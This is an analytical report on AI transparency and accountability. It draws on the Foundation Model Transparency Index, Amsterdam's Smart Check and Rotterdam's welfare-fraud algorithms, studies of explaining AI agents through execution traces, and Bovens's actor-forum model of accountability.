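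A company can publish a model and still reveal little about how it built the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models' weights. The company Writer doesn't release its model's weights and scored 72.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, probably in part because the index changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators exactly the same, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also added four companies, none of which scored above 32. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent, which matters because companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as the rest. A company that writes its own report can disclose information that nobody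 outside it could have found.

Some companies also disclosed less than before. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. Of the nine companies with scores in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025. But the six companies with scores for all three years still averaged about seven points higher in 2025 than in 2023, although Meta's score fell by 23 points.

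A score out of 100 doesn't show what a company has left out. Every company earned the point for publishing terms of use and none earned the point for disclosing the overlap between training and test data, but the two count equally. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it, which is useful to know but doesn't provide the information itself. The scorers rely on what companies publish or submit, so a false statement could earn a point if nobody noticed.

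The index measures developers, not the organisations that use their models to make decisions. If the invented lender bought a model from a company that scored 95, applicants would still know nothing about the lender's cut-off, caseworkers or record supplier. They also couldn't tell from the score whether the model was accurate or fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to be open, which makes it a better test of what disclosure can achieve. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's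 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The city chose an interpretable model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that did well in the accuracy comparisons. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. If an application scored above 0.56, the city sent it for further investigation.

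Amsterdam also sought outside opinions on the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it, but the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the city to stop in March 2022. The council argued that the model affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of the project under its Dutch name, describes the council's input as valuable. The city removed some features in response, including age, but continued the project.

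The first test used recent applications, and staff rechecked those that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

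The model treated foreigners worse by the measure in the second row, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the third, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People can't tell what an organisation means by calling a model fair unless they know which measure it chose.

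By the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The data scientists tried to correct this by *reweighting* the training data. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities, and less to people with non-Western ones, among past cases that investigators had considered worth investigating. They did the opposite with the remaining cases. After they retrained the model, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

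The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and September 2023 (accounts differ on the exact dates). Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

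Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance might account for some of it, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and result leaves few in each category.

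The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for these findings. Lighthouse Reports published its aggregated data and code, so its conclusions are easier to check. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

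The model's 15 curves showed how each feature affected the score, but a reader could not have learned from them that the model would wrongly flag more women. Sex was not a feature, and the result depended on who applied and what investigators found. The city and the reporters discovered the biases by comparing outcomes between groups. Knowing about the first bias did not give the city a reliable way to fix it. Reweighting also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city later acknowledged that it had not examined parenthood in its bias analysis.

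Stopping the model didn't make the process fair either, because the city went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Disclosure revealed faults in both methods but didn't fix them. It did help end the pilot before the model affected more people.

The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and remains misleading. It correctly marks Smart Check as out of use, names the types of data and explains how staff would check the model's advice. But it omits the cut-off and the pilot's results, and it still lists more equal treatment and better selection among the advantages. A resident who read only this entry could reasonably conclude that the model had worked.

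### Seeing a system without controlling it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the idea that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and doubt that opening a black box would be enough, even where it is possible.

The Smart Check case supports their view about control. The Participation Council received a detailed presentation on the model's data, parameters and bias analysis, and could ask questions. It understood enough to object, and one of its concerns, that the model might discriminate, proved well founded. But it could only give advice. Elected city council members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. An alderman who had the authority to stop the project decided to do so.

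This is an argument for adding powers while keeping transparency. If the city had kept the model and its results secret, neither the alderman nor his critics would have had much evidence to act on.

### Too much information

Publishing more can make the important parts harder to find. The applicant would gain little from receiving all nine of the lender's records, since she would have to search logs and test results for the one entry about her. A lender wanting to hide a recent change in its cut-off could put it on page 300 of a complete and accurate document.

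Even specialists miss public information about companies. When Wan and colleagues compared their own search with an AI agent's, the agent found extra material on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found material the agent had missed on an average of eight. The agent helped most with facts scattered across many pages, but it also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its work.

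Longer reports don't always contain more information. Wan and colleagues found that company disclosures have become wordier, mostly because the index now requires more specific answers. Some of the extra text explains why a company won't answer. Anthropic, for example, responded to 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

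Companies have reasons to withhold information, some better than others. Google told the index team that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, especially when combined with details of the model's structure and data. It also warned that describing training data could help attackers *poison* the data by planting harmful examples for a model to learn from. Suppliers to governments make similar claims. In an investigation of Danish welfare algorithms published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the technology company NNIT cited confidentiality when it declined to give details of its contracts.

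IBM's results make the broadest version of this argument doubtful. It earned all 34 points for inputs, including those for data and computing power, and is still in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for such information before they buy, so its competitors may have less to gain from disclosing as much. Security is a less convincing reason for disclosing nothing. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that the level of detail they ask for reduces security little, if at all.

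Privacy limits what an organisation can reveal about other people. The lender could not publish its past borrowers' records to prove that it had trained the formula properly. But it could show the applicant her own file, which is the record she needs most.

Whether people can game a published model depends on whether they can fake what it measures. If the lender published its formula, an applicant with a low income would learn that a higher income could get her the loan. She might then exaggerate her earnings if the lender took her word for them. If it checked her payslips, she would have to earn more, which the lender should welcome. Publishing a fraud-detection model is riskier, because dishonest applicants could use its list of warning signs to avoid detection. The risk of gaming does not justify hiding the appeal route, the reasons for an earlier change of cut-off or the results for different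 groups, since publishing those would hardly help anyone cheat.

### Different information for different audiences

One reply to these objections is to give each audience only what it needs. The invented lender could do this as follows:

- The applicant gets her own data, the sources of those data, the cut-off that applied to her and instructions for appealing.
- The caseworker gets the same information, along with known weaknesses of the model and examples of cases that need a closer look.
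- An auditor or regulator gets the formula, the logs and enough individual records to test them, under a duty of confidentiality.
- The public gets the purpose, the types of data, the refusal rates and the results for each group.

Amsterdam similarly described the project to the public in the register and gave reporters several versions of the model, along with code and documents. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The totals were broken down by eight demographic characteristics, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood, and let the reporters follow the model from training to pilot.

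Graded disclosure needs a competent audience at every level. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. If the regulator never opened the lender's confidential logs, the system would be no more open to challenge than a secret one.

The audience also has to trust the people who run the tests. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that Amsterdam could have sent it false figures, although it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. The more serious problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. For example, it could not recreate its split between training and test data. Officials were willing to share that information but no longer had it when the reporters asked.

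## The case for applying interpretability to the model and transparency to the whole system

People can understand a model and still know little about the system around it. Amsterdam's data scientists, for example, could read every curve in the Smart Check model, but the city had lost some of the records it needed to reproduce its own results. Some authors distinguish the two kinds of knowledge by using *interpretability* for how well people understand a model and *transparency* for information about the whole decision system.

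### The argument in steps

The case for this division runs as follows:

1. A model turns an input into an output. What then happens to a person also depends on where the input came from, the decision rule, the reviewers and the appeal route.
2. Someone can understand the model without knowing about the rest of the system.
3. Someone can know about the rest of the system without understanding the model.
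4. Finding out about the model and finding out about the rest of the system therefore take different evidence, which different people often hold.
5. If one word covers both, an organisation can supply one and take credit for the other.
6. Researchers already use "interpretability" mostly for models, and standards bodies already use "transparency" for systems.
7. People should therefore use "interpretability" for a single model and "transparency" for the whole decision system.

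The loan case supports the claims about how systems work. An analyst may know the formula but nothing about the copied record, and a compliance officer who has read every log may still be unable to follow a large neural network.

The claims about which words to use are easier to dispute, because someone can accept the distinction and still prefer other names for it. In the invented contract dispute, the vendor delivered a network that nobody could follow and defended it as transparent. Using the same word for two things caused that trouble, but the two sides could also have avoided it by writing "model transparency" and "system transparency".

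### Two versions of the proposal

Authors who separate the terms in this way disagree about whether the model itself is part of what transparency covers. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, leaves it out. He sorts the terms by the questions people ask:

- *Interpretability:* how does the system or model function, and how did it produce a particular output?
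- *Transparency:* how did people design and test the system, and who governs it?
- *Traceability:* what evidence would someone need to investigate the system's behaviour?

Transparency in this sense covers the institutions and people that build and use a system, and the rules that control them, but not how the system works. Traceability covers the datasets, the algorithms and records of how the system reached its decisions. The organisation has to keep these records while the system runs, because nobody can explain a decision afterwards without the right data.

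In the loan case, interpretability covers the sum that leads to 0.70. Transparency covers the lender's tests, its instructions to caseworkers and its reasons for lowering the cut-off. Traceability covers the log showing which file the missed payment came from. A lender could therefore be fully transparent in Mittelstadt's sense and still not have that log, which is the one record the applicant needs.

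Mittelstadt also allows a broad reading of interpretability that extends beyond a single model to a system's effects on the people who rely on it, such as how its recommendation influenced a doctor's diagnosis. He warns that his conventions may not be universal and may contradict other work.

Innani and colleagues take the broader view of transparency and treat the model as one layer of what an organisation discloses. They define seven terms for AI that examines tissue samples and specify what kind of thing each one applies to.

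| Term | What has the property | What someone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The model | Whether a pathologist can follow its reasoning from its structure or outputs, with nothing added |
| Explainability | Evidence that accompanies an output, such as a heatmap | Whether the evidence is faithful and suits the situation |
| Transparency | The system, through its documentation | Whether people have enough information to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern it |
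| Causal validity | An explanation | Whether the highlighted feature influences the prediction |
| Causability | An explanation, as an expert judges it | Whether it helps a pathologist reach a medically useful understanding |
| Justifiability | The governance of the system's use | Whether the evidence is good enough to defend using it |
| Contestability | The workflow | Whether pathologists and patients can challenge or override an output |

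The documentation that makes a system transparent covers the model's architecture and parameters, the make-up of the training data, how staff prepared the images, how well the system works for different groups, and how it is known to fail. Innani and colleagues give two examples of how the terms differ. A vendor might provide a heatmap for every tissue slide but withhold the architecture and the details of its training patients. That product is explainable but not transparent, and a hospital cannot tell whether its own patients resemble the ones in the training data. In the second example, a model with billions of parameters is transparent because its developer has published it along with its training data, but people still cannot follow how it works.

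Under their definition, even a huge network can be interpretable if its output is something a pathologist already reasons about, such as a count of dividing cells. The pathologist can check the count by looking at the slide, even if she has no idea how the network produced it. But nobody can directly observe the loan applicant's risk of default, so the only way to check the 0.70 is through the model and the data behind it.

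Innani and colleagues credit their system-level sense of transparency to Lipton and to emerging regulatory frameworks, but they are wrong about Lipton. His three tests for transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concern a model and its training, such as whether a person can step through the model's calculations. They don't cover documentation or governance, such as what a hospital should disclose. Lipton's "transparency" is much closer to what Innani and colleagues call interpretability.

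A lender that publishes everything except its formula could still be transparent by Mittelstadt's definition, because its design, testing and governance are open to view. By the broader definition, it has left out a layer. The broader definition seems better for this report's purposes, since an auditor needs to run the model to test the lender for discrimination, and it would be odd to call a system transparent if auditors can't access the part that produces the scores.

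A drawback of the broader version is that the formula now comes under both terms, because publishing it is a matter of transparency and understanding it is a matter of interpretability. The proposal therefore combines two distinctions, one between the model and the whole system and the other between having information and understanding it.

### What a perfect attribution leaves open

Suppose the lender gives the applicant a perfectly faithful feature attribution and states the baseline, and she understands it. She still cannot work out from the attribution how the rest of the system operates.

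The attribution depends on three things:

φ = A(f, x, b)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's data, b is the baseline and A is the attribution method. The rest of the decision system, r, includes the cut-off, the origin of the data, the caseworkers and the appeal route. The formula does not contain r, so two systems with the same f, x and b have the same attribution even if they differ in r. It is therefore impossible to recover r from the attribution.

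The table compares four versions of the lender's system. All four use the same model, applicant's data and baseline (someone with neither problem).

| Cut-off | Whose missed payment is it? | Human review | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Someone else's | None | 0.35 | 0.25 | loan granted |
| 0.40 | Someone else's | None | 0.35 | 0.25 | loan refused |
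| 0.40 | The applicant's | None | 0.35 | 0.25 | loan refused |
| 0.40 | Someone else's | A caseworker spots the error and overrides the score | 0.35 | 0.25 | loan granted |

The attribution is the same whoever missed the payment, because the model receives M = 1 from the file whether or not that entry is true. If the record company corrected the file, M would change to 0, and the contributions would become 0.20 for income and 0 for the missed payment.

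Any current or future explanation method that uses only the model, the input and a baseline has the same limit as Shapley values. Even if the applicant knew all four numbers in the complete formula, she could not learn from them where the lender got her record.

The proof may seem trivial, but organisations can exploit the gap it describes. In Innani and colleagues' example, the vendor gives the hospital an explanation for every slide, which could easily look like openness. Yet the hospital could collect any number of heatmaps and still not know the ages of the patients in the training data.

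An attribution can still lead the applicant to the false record, but only if she combines it with something she already knows. An applicant who could not remember whether she had paid a bill late six years ago could not tell from the attribution that the record was false.

### Attributing the refusal instead of the score

A defender of attributions could reply that the lender should explain the decision instead of the score, because the applicant cares about the refusal. If the output is 1 when the lender refuses the loan and 0 when it grants it, the Shapley calculation works as before, and the cut-off now affects the result.

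| Cut-off | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payment | Would a corrected record get her the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | She gets it anyway |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

With the cut-off at 0.40, a refusal takes both problems, so whichever feature switches second gets all the credit. With the cut-off at 0.15, either problem is enough, so whichever switches first gets all the credit. Each feature's average credit is one half in both cases, but correcting the record would get the applicant the loan only if the cut-off were 0.40. Attributing the decision therefore takes the cut-off into account without revealing what it is.

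The lender could also treat the cut-off as a third feature, with last month's 0.75 as its baseline value. The refusal then requires a low income, a missed payment and the new cut-off, and each gets a third of the credit. This explanation is more useful because the applicant learns that the lender changed its rule. But someone first has to know that the rule changed and what it was before. Similarly, an analyst who knew about the copied record could include the copying in the calculation, but no calculation on the lender's existing data would uncover it.

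Attribution measures what made a difference to an outcome, so some of the most important facts about a decision system would get no credit even if the analyst included them. The identity of the manager who approved the new cut-off contributes 0, because the applicant would still have been unsuccessful if a different manager had approved it. Her right to appeal also contributes 0, because it takes effect only after the refusal. Yet she needs to know whether she can appeal, and an auditor may need to know whether the manager had the authority to change the cut-off.

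### Objections from established usage

The distinction still holds, but the choice of words is a practical problem because many people already use them differently. Lipton applies "transparency" to models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on how developers use and track data for language models, treats transparency as a broad field that includes both interpretability and explainability. It describes interpretability as a passive property of a model, and explainability as involving an active process that produces reasons people can understand.

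"Explanation" is just as flexible. Mittelstadt describes a scheme from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on society. Only the rationale is mainly about how the model reached its output. Under this scheme, the lender's appeal instructions could count as part of an explanation, whereas the proposal would put them under transparency.

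The loan case can show that a request for "transparency" or "an explanation" is incomplete until someone says what it is about, but no argument about the case can show that these authors are using the words wrongly. Anyone writing a policy or contract can follow the proposal, but should still say each time whether they mean the model or the system.

A deeper objection is that NIST describes all the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including interpretability, as "socio-technical system attributes", meaning that they depend on people and organisations as well as technology. NIST adds that transparency and accountability also relate to a system's processes and external setting, which fits the proposal to apply transparency to the whole system. But it does not support the idea that interpretability belongs to the model alone.

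NIST's point weakens the claim that someone can understand a model without knowing about the rest of the system. Anyone can do the loan formula's arithmetic, but no one can tell from the formula alone that M describes the record company's file. A slightly corrected claim is that people can follow a model's calculations without knowing about the rest of the system, but may need some of that knowledge to understand what the inputs and outputs mean. Interpretability is still about the model, even if some of the evidence comes from outside it.

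The proposal also has no word for how well someone understands the system as a whole. Suppose the applicant receives her file, the cut-off log and the review policy, and understands each document, but does not realise that a caseworker could have overridden the score because of the error in her file. Tomsett and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which applies to systems, would cover this gap in her understanding. Someone who restricts interpretability to single models needs a longer description, such as saying that the disclosure was complete but hard to use.

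### Systems with no single model

Many systems contain several models, so it may be unclear which one people should be able to interpret. The lender might use one model to read payslips, another to detect forged documents, the risk formula to score applicants and a language model to write its letters. If the payslip model misreads a monthly income of $3,100 as $1,300, it might set L to 1. The risk formula would then work correctly on the wrong input. An analyst could understand the formula perfectly and never find the fault, because it arose in the payslip model.

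Even a single language model has unclear boundaries. Hohensinner and colleagues place its parameters and architecture inside the system and its training data, prompts and outputs outside. They call some components grey zones, such as a program that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it or a filter that changes the answer afterwards. If a filter deletes a sentence from a refusal letter, the user might blame the model for leaving it out. Hohensinner and colleagues also note that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data. A person with every parameter could not look up which document a piece of information came from.

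AI *agents* are harder still. An agent carries out a task in a series of steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and chooses each step based on earlier results. The log of those steps is called an *execution trace*. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared traces with feature attributions to see which are more useful for diagnosing failures.

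The researchers began with ordinary classifiers that sorted job adverts into IT jobs and others. For the simpler classifier, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable when they changed the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They then studied an agent that attempted 50 airline customer service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight. A second language model read each trace, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and checked it for six kinds of fault.

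The fault with the strongest link to failure was losing track of the state of the task, for instance by relying on a restriction that no longer applied. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with this fault and 73.5 per cent of the runs without it. (These percentages imply 31 successes, although the paper gives 28 elsewhere.)

Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes/no facts, one for each kind of fault. They trained a simple model to predict success from these facts and applied SHAP, an attribution method, to it. Straying from the user's intent had the largest average contribution, at 0.47, followed by losing track of the state, at 0.42. A developer could use this ranking to decide which kind of fault to work on, but not to find out why the agent cancelled a particular customer's flight. For that she would need the trace, which would show the step at which the agent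 went wrong.

The comparison is uneven because the researchers applied SHAP to their small model of success, not to the language model that ran the agent, and the six facts came from the traces in the first place. The traces do not establish causes either. Incorrect use of tools was more common in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent), which Chaduvula and colleagues think may be because the successful runs used tools in more complex ways. The sample was small, and the agent used an OpenAI model from April 2025. But regardless of the numbers, a feature attribution explains one output, and a long task consists of many actions, each of which changes what the agent does next.

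Raw traces can be too long for most people to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn them into reports for users. Their method splits the user's goal into separate requirements and asks three yes/no questions about each requirement at each step:

- Does the agent act as if it has met the requirement?
- Does information from the agent itself, such as its notes, support that?
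- Does information from outside the agent, such as the result of a search, support it?

The three answers can combine in eight ways, and in four of them the agent's behaviour does not match the evidence. Suppose a lender's agent has to confirm an applicant's income before it refuses her. If it refuses her without a payslip or any other evidence of income, the first answer is "yes", the other two are "no", and the report flags a mismatch. For each requirement it treats as met, the report has to cite the supporting entry in the trace so that a reader can check it.

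People and language models rated summaries based on these reports as more faithful and complete than summaries a language model wrote directly from the trace. The method does not check whether the agent's final answer is correct, and Vineis and colleagues assume that the log contains enough information to reconstruct what happened.

Traces fit the proposal well because they show how the parts of a system worked together. People can then apply "interpretability" to each model and "transparency" to the records that connect them. But a trace is only one of those records, and the argument about attributions applies to it too. A trace of the loan agent might show that it opened the applicant's file and found a missed payment. The trace would be the same whether the missed payment was the applicant's or someone else's, and whether or not anyone had authorised the agent to refuse loans without human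 approval.

### What reporters learned about Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is a good test of the proposal because reporters obtained the model and several other kinds of record. From 2017 to 2021 the city used machine learning to score about 30,000 people on welfare for their risk of breaking the rules. Those with the highest scores, typically 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, could face an investigation.

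*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, working for Lighthouse Reports, examined the model. Nobody could realistically follow such a model by reading it. It used 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so scoring one person could take as many as 4,500 yes/no answers. The effect of one input could also depend on others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, explains that being male might raise the score for some people and lower it for others.

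The reporters ran it instead. They made two copies of the records of the 12,707 people in the training data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. They scored both copies and compared the results, then did the same for other characteristics. The table shows some of their findings and what they needed to reach them.

| Finding | Evidence it required |
|---|---|
| People were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score if the reporters gave them poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | The model file and realistic personal records |
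| People were 1.25 times as likely to get a high-risk score as women than as men | The model file and realistic personal records |
| The training data included only 52 people under 27, although about 880 would have matched their share of welfare recipients | The training data and population figures |
| About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample | Internal documents |
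| The city's code contained a test for bias that the city never ran | The source code and the city's answers |
| Caseworkers' instructions did not mention that the algorithm used their notes | The caseworkers' manual |

Measuring the effect of poor Dutch required the model file. The city could have published its purpose, its procedures and the names of all 315 inputs without showing how much each input mattered. This supports the broader version of the proposal, in which an organisation's disclosures include the model. In Mittelstadt's scheme, handing over the file would probably count as traceability instead.

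Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. The reporters could not tell why from the model file. They needed the training data to discover that the model had learned this pattern from very few young people. The city had refused to release those data for privacy reasons. It sent charts instead, but accidentally included the underlying records, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed them.

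Some inputs made little sense without information from the city, which supports NIST's objection. The model received a 1 if a caseworker had written any comment in a certain field and a 0 if the field was blank, so a comment praising someone's motivation had the same effect as one criticising it. About half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language. When reporters asked what the code meant, the city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city did not know. A reader could not have interpreted a question about that code even after following every branch of all 500 trees.

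The model file also did not determine on its own who faced an investigation. Because the city ranked people, someone with an unchanged score could move onto the list if other people's scores fell or the city decided to investigate more people. The city also selected people at random and through checks on particular groups, so a person could be investigated without a high score. The Pulitzer Center reports that auditors found residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Residents could not have learned this from an attribution of their scores.

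*gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by Rotterdam's court of audit, found further gaps that no analysis of the model could fill. The auditors could not trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions, and concluded that it had organised responsibility for the algorithm poorly. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. It accepted all six recommendations. A later audit was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

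The reporters still did not know which people in the training data had broken the rules, so they could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged men and women, as reporters later did in Amsterdam. The city also declined to give details of how it had selected people for the investigations that supplied the training data. If it had selected most women because of tip-offs and most men at random, the model might have learned to associate women with fraud for that reason alone. The tests were also limited because changing one characteristic can create unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

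Access to this much information was unusual. Lighthouse Reports had asked dozens of cities, and according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiations. A full account appeared six years after the city first used the algorithm.

### Four combinations of model and system

After the investigation, Rotterdam's model was no easier to follow, but outsiders knew far more about the system. The reverse can happen when an organisation replaces a complicated model with a simple one but keeps its records secret.

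Whether interpretability or transparency matters more depends on what has gone wrong. The refused applicant's problem is a false record and she needs to see her file, so she would be better off with a transparent system whose model nobody can follow than with a secretive system that uses a simple formula. If the problem were instead a programming error that added 0.30 for everyone with a low income, an analyst could spot it quickly in the four-number formula but might never find it in a large network.

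The table gives an example of each combination. Here, a model is opaque if it is too complicated to follow, and a system is opaque if the people it affects lack important information about it. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and a system may be transparent to a regulator but opaque to an applicant.

| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable model** | The lender uses its four-number formula, publishes its cut-offs and shows the applicant her file. She can check the sum and find the copied record. | The lender uses the same formula but keeps its cut-offs and files secret. Its analysts can explain the 0.70, but nobody discovers that the record is false. |
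| **Opaque model** | The lender uses a large neural network, publishes its cut-offs and results for each group, and shows the applicant her file. She can find the copied record, but nobody can follow how the network reached her score. | Rotterdam used 500 decision trees, and residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. |

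## Accountability: who must answer for a decision, to whom, and with what consequences

A person can find an error in her record and still be unable to get it corrected. Rebecca Sheppard's credit report listed her ex-husband's debt. She had all the information she needed, but until she sued, she had no one who could make the credit bureaus justify themselves.

### An actor, a forum and three stages

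The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever it answers to, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens was writing about officials in the European Union, but many researchers now apply his definition to algorithms. He divides the process into three stages:

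1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and, if something has gone wrong, usually explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the actor about the information or the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose the refused applicant complains to an ombudsman. The lender has to hand over her file, the formula and the log of cut-offs. It says that it lowered the cut-off because defaults were rising. The ombudsman asks why nobody compared the name on the missed payment with hers, and the lender answers that this was the job of the company that keeps the records. The ombudsman finds that the lender should have checked the name before refusing her, and recommends that it reconsider her application.

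Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot impose a penalty. Consequences can include bad publicity or pressure from a parliament that has read the ombudsman's findings. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but Bovens thinks that without some possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

His definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. A press release from the lender doesn't count, because it isn't addressed to a forum that can ask questions. Consultation doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done, so Amsterdam's Participation Council was taking part in policy-making when it advised against the Smart Check model before the pilot. A manager's order to caseworkers to check every file is also excluded, because it is a form of control that doesn't require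 anyone to justify anything.

If the lender bought its formula from an outside developer, four parties contributed to the refusal, and each could answer to a different forum.

| Actor | Possible forum | What it would have to justify | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The lender, as its customer | How it tested the formula and whether it warned about errors in credit records | Loss of the contract |
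| Lender | Regulator or ombudsman | The lower cut-off and its reliance on an unchecked record | A fine, or pressure to reconsider |
| Record company | Court or regulator | The method that matched another person's payment to her file | An order to correct the file or pay compensation |
| Caseworker | Her manager | Why she accepted the score without opening the file | Retraining or discipline |

The lender appears both as an actor and as a forum. Bovens describes similar chains in government, where civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to the voters. An organisation may also answer to several forums that want different things, which he calls the *problem of many eyes*. The lender's shareholders might praise the lower cut-off for reducing losses while a regulator criticises it for excluding people on low incomes.

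*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) uses Bovens's framework to review 242 articles on algorithmic accountability. The resulting definition, quoted in full in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (Poechhacker and Kacianka, 2021), describes a "networked account" in which developers, decision-makers and users may each have to justify what they did at different stages of a system's life. They may account for one part of the system (a *modular* account) or for all of it (an *integral* account). The four rows of the table are modular accounts. Even if all four parties answered honestly, their forums might never compare the accounts they received, and nobody would have explained how a false record, a new cut-off and an unopened file together led to a refusal.

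### Virtue, mechanism and liability

People also use "accountable" as a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) calls this sense accountability as a *virtue*, meaning a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsibly, and distinguishes it from accountability as a *mechanism*, the relation between actor and forum. The virtue sense is especially common in American usage. A survey Bovens cites found that between 2001 and 2006, each two-year term of the US Congress produced 50 to 70 bills with "accountability" in the title, most of which hardly used the word again.

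Accountability can mean a virtue or a mechanism, and an organisation can have one without the other. A conscientious lender might correct mistakes promptly although nobody could make it do so, while a careless one might have to answer to a strict regulator. The virtue is hard to assess because people disagree about what it requires. A mechanism is easier to identify, because someone can check whether a forum, such as a regulator, has the right to ask questions and what it can do about the answers.

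*Liability* is a separate concept, though people frequently conflate it with responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an accountable party, who answers for harm, from a liable party, who compensates the victim. The record company could pay the applicant a settlement without telling anyone how it had matched the files, and the same method could then put a stranger's missed payment in someone else's file. The caseworker might have to explain herself to her manager without owing the applicant anything.

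Authors disagree about what an actor can face consequences for. Poechhacker and Kacianka describe a definition from a critic of Bovens in which the forum may punish an actor that fails to inform it or to justify its decisions. A lender that gave a full account of a terrible decision would have done its duty under that definition, but Bovens's would still let the forum judge the decision itself. Bovens's definition suits the loan case better because the applicant wants the lender to change its decision as well as explain it.

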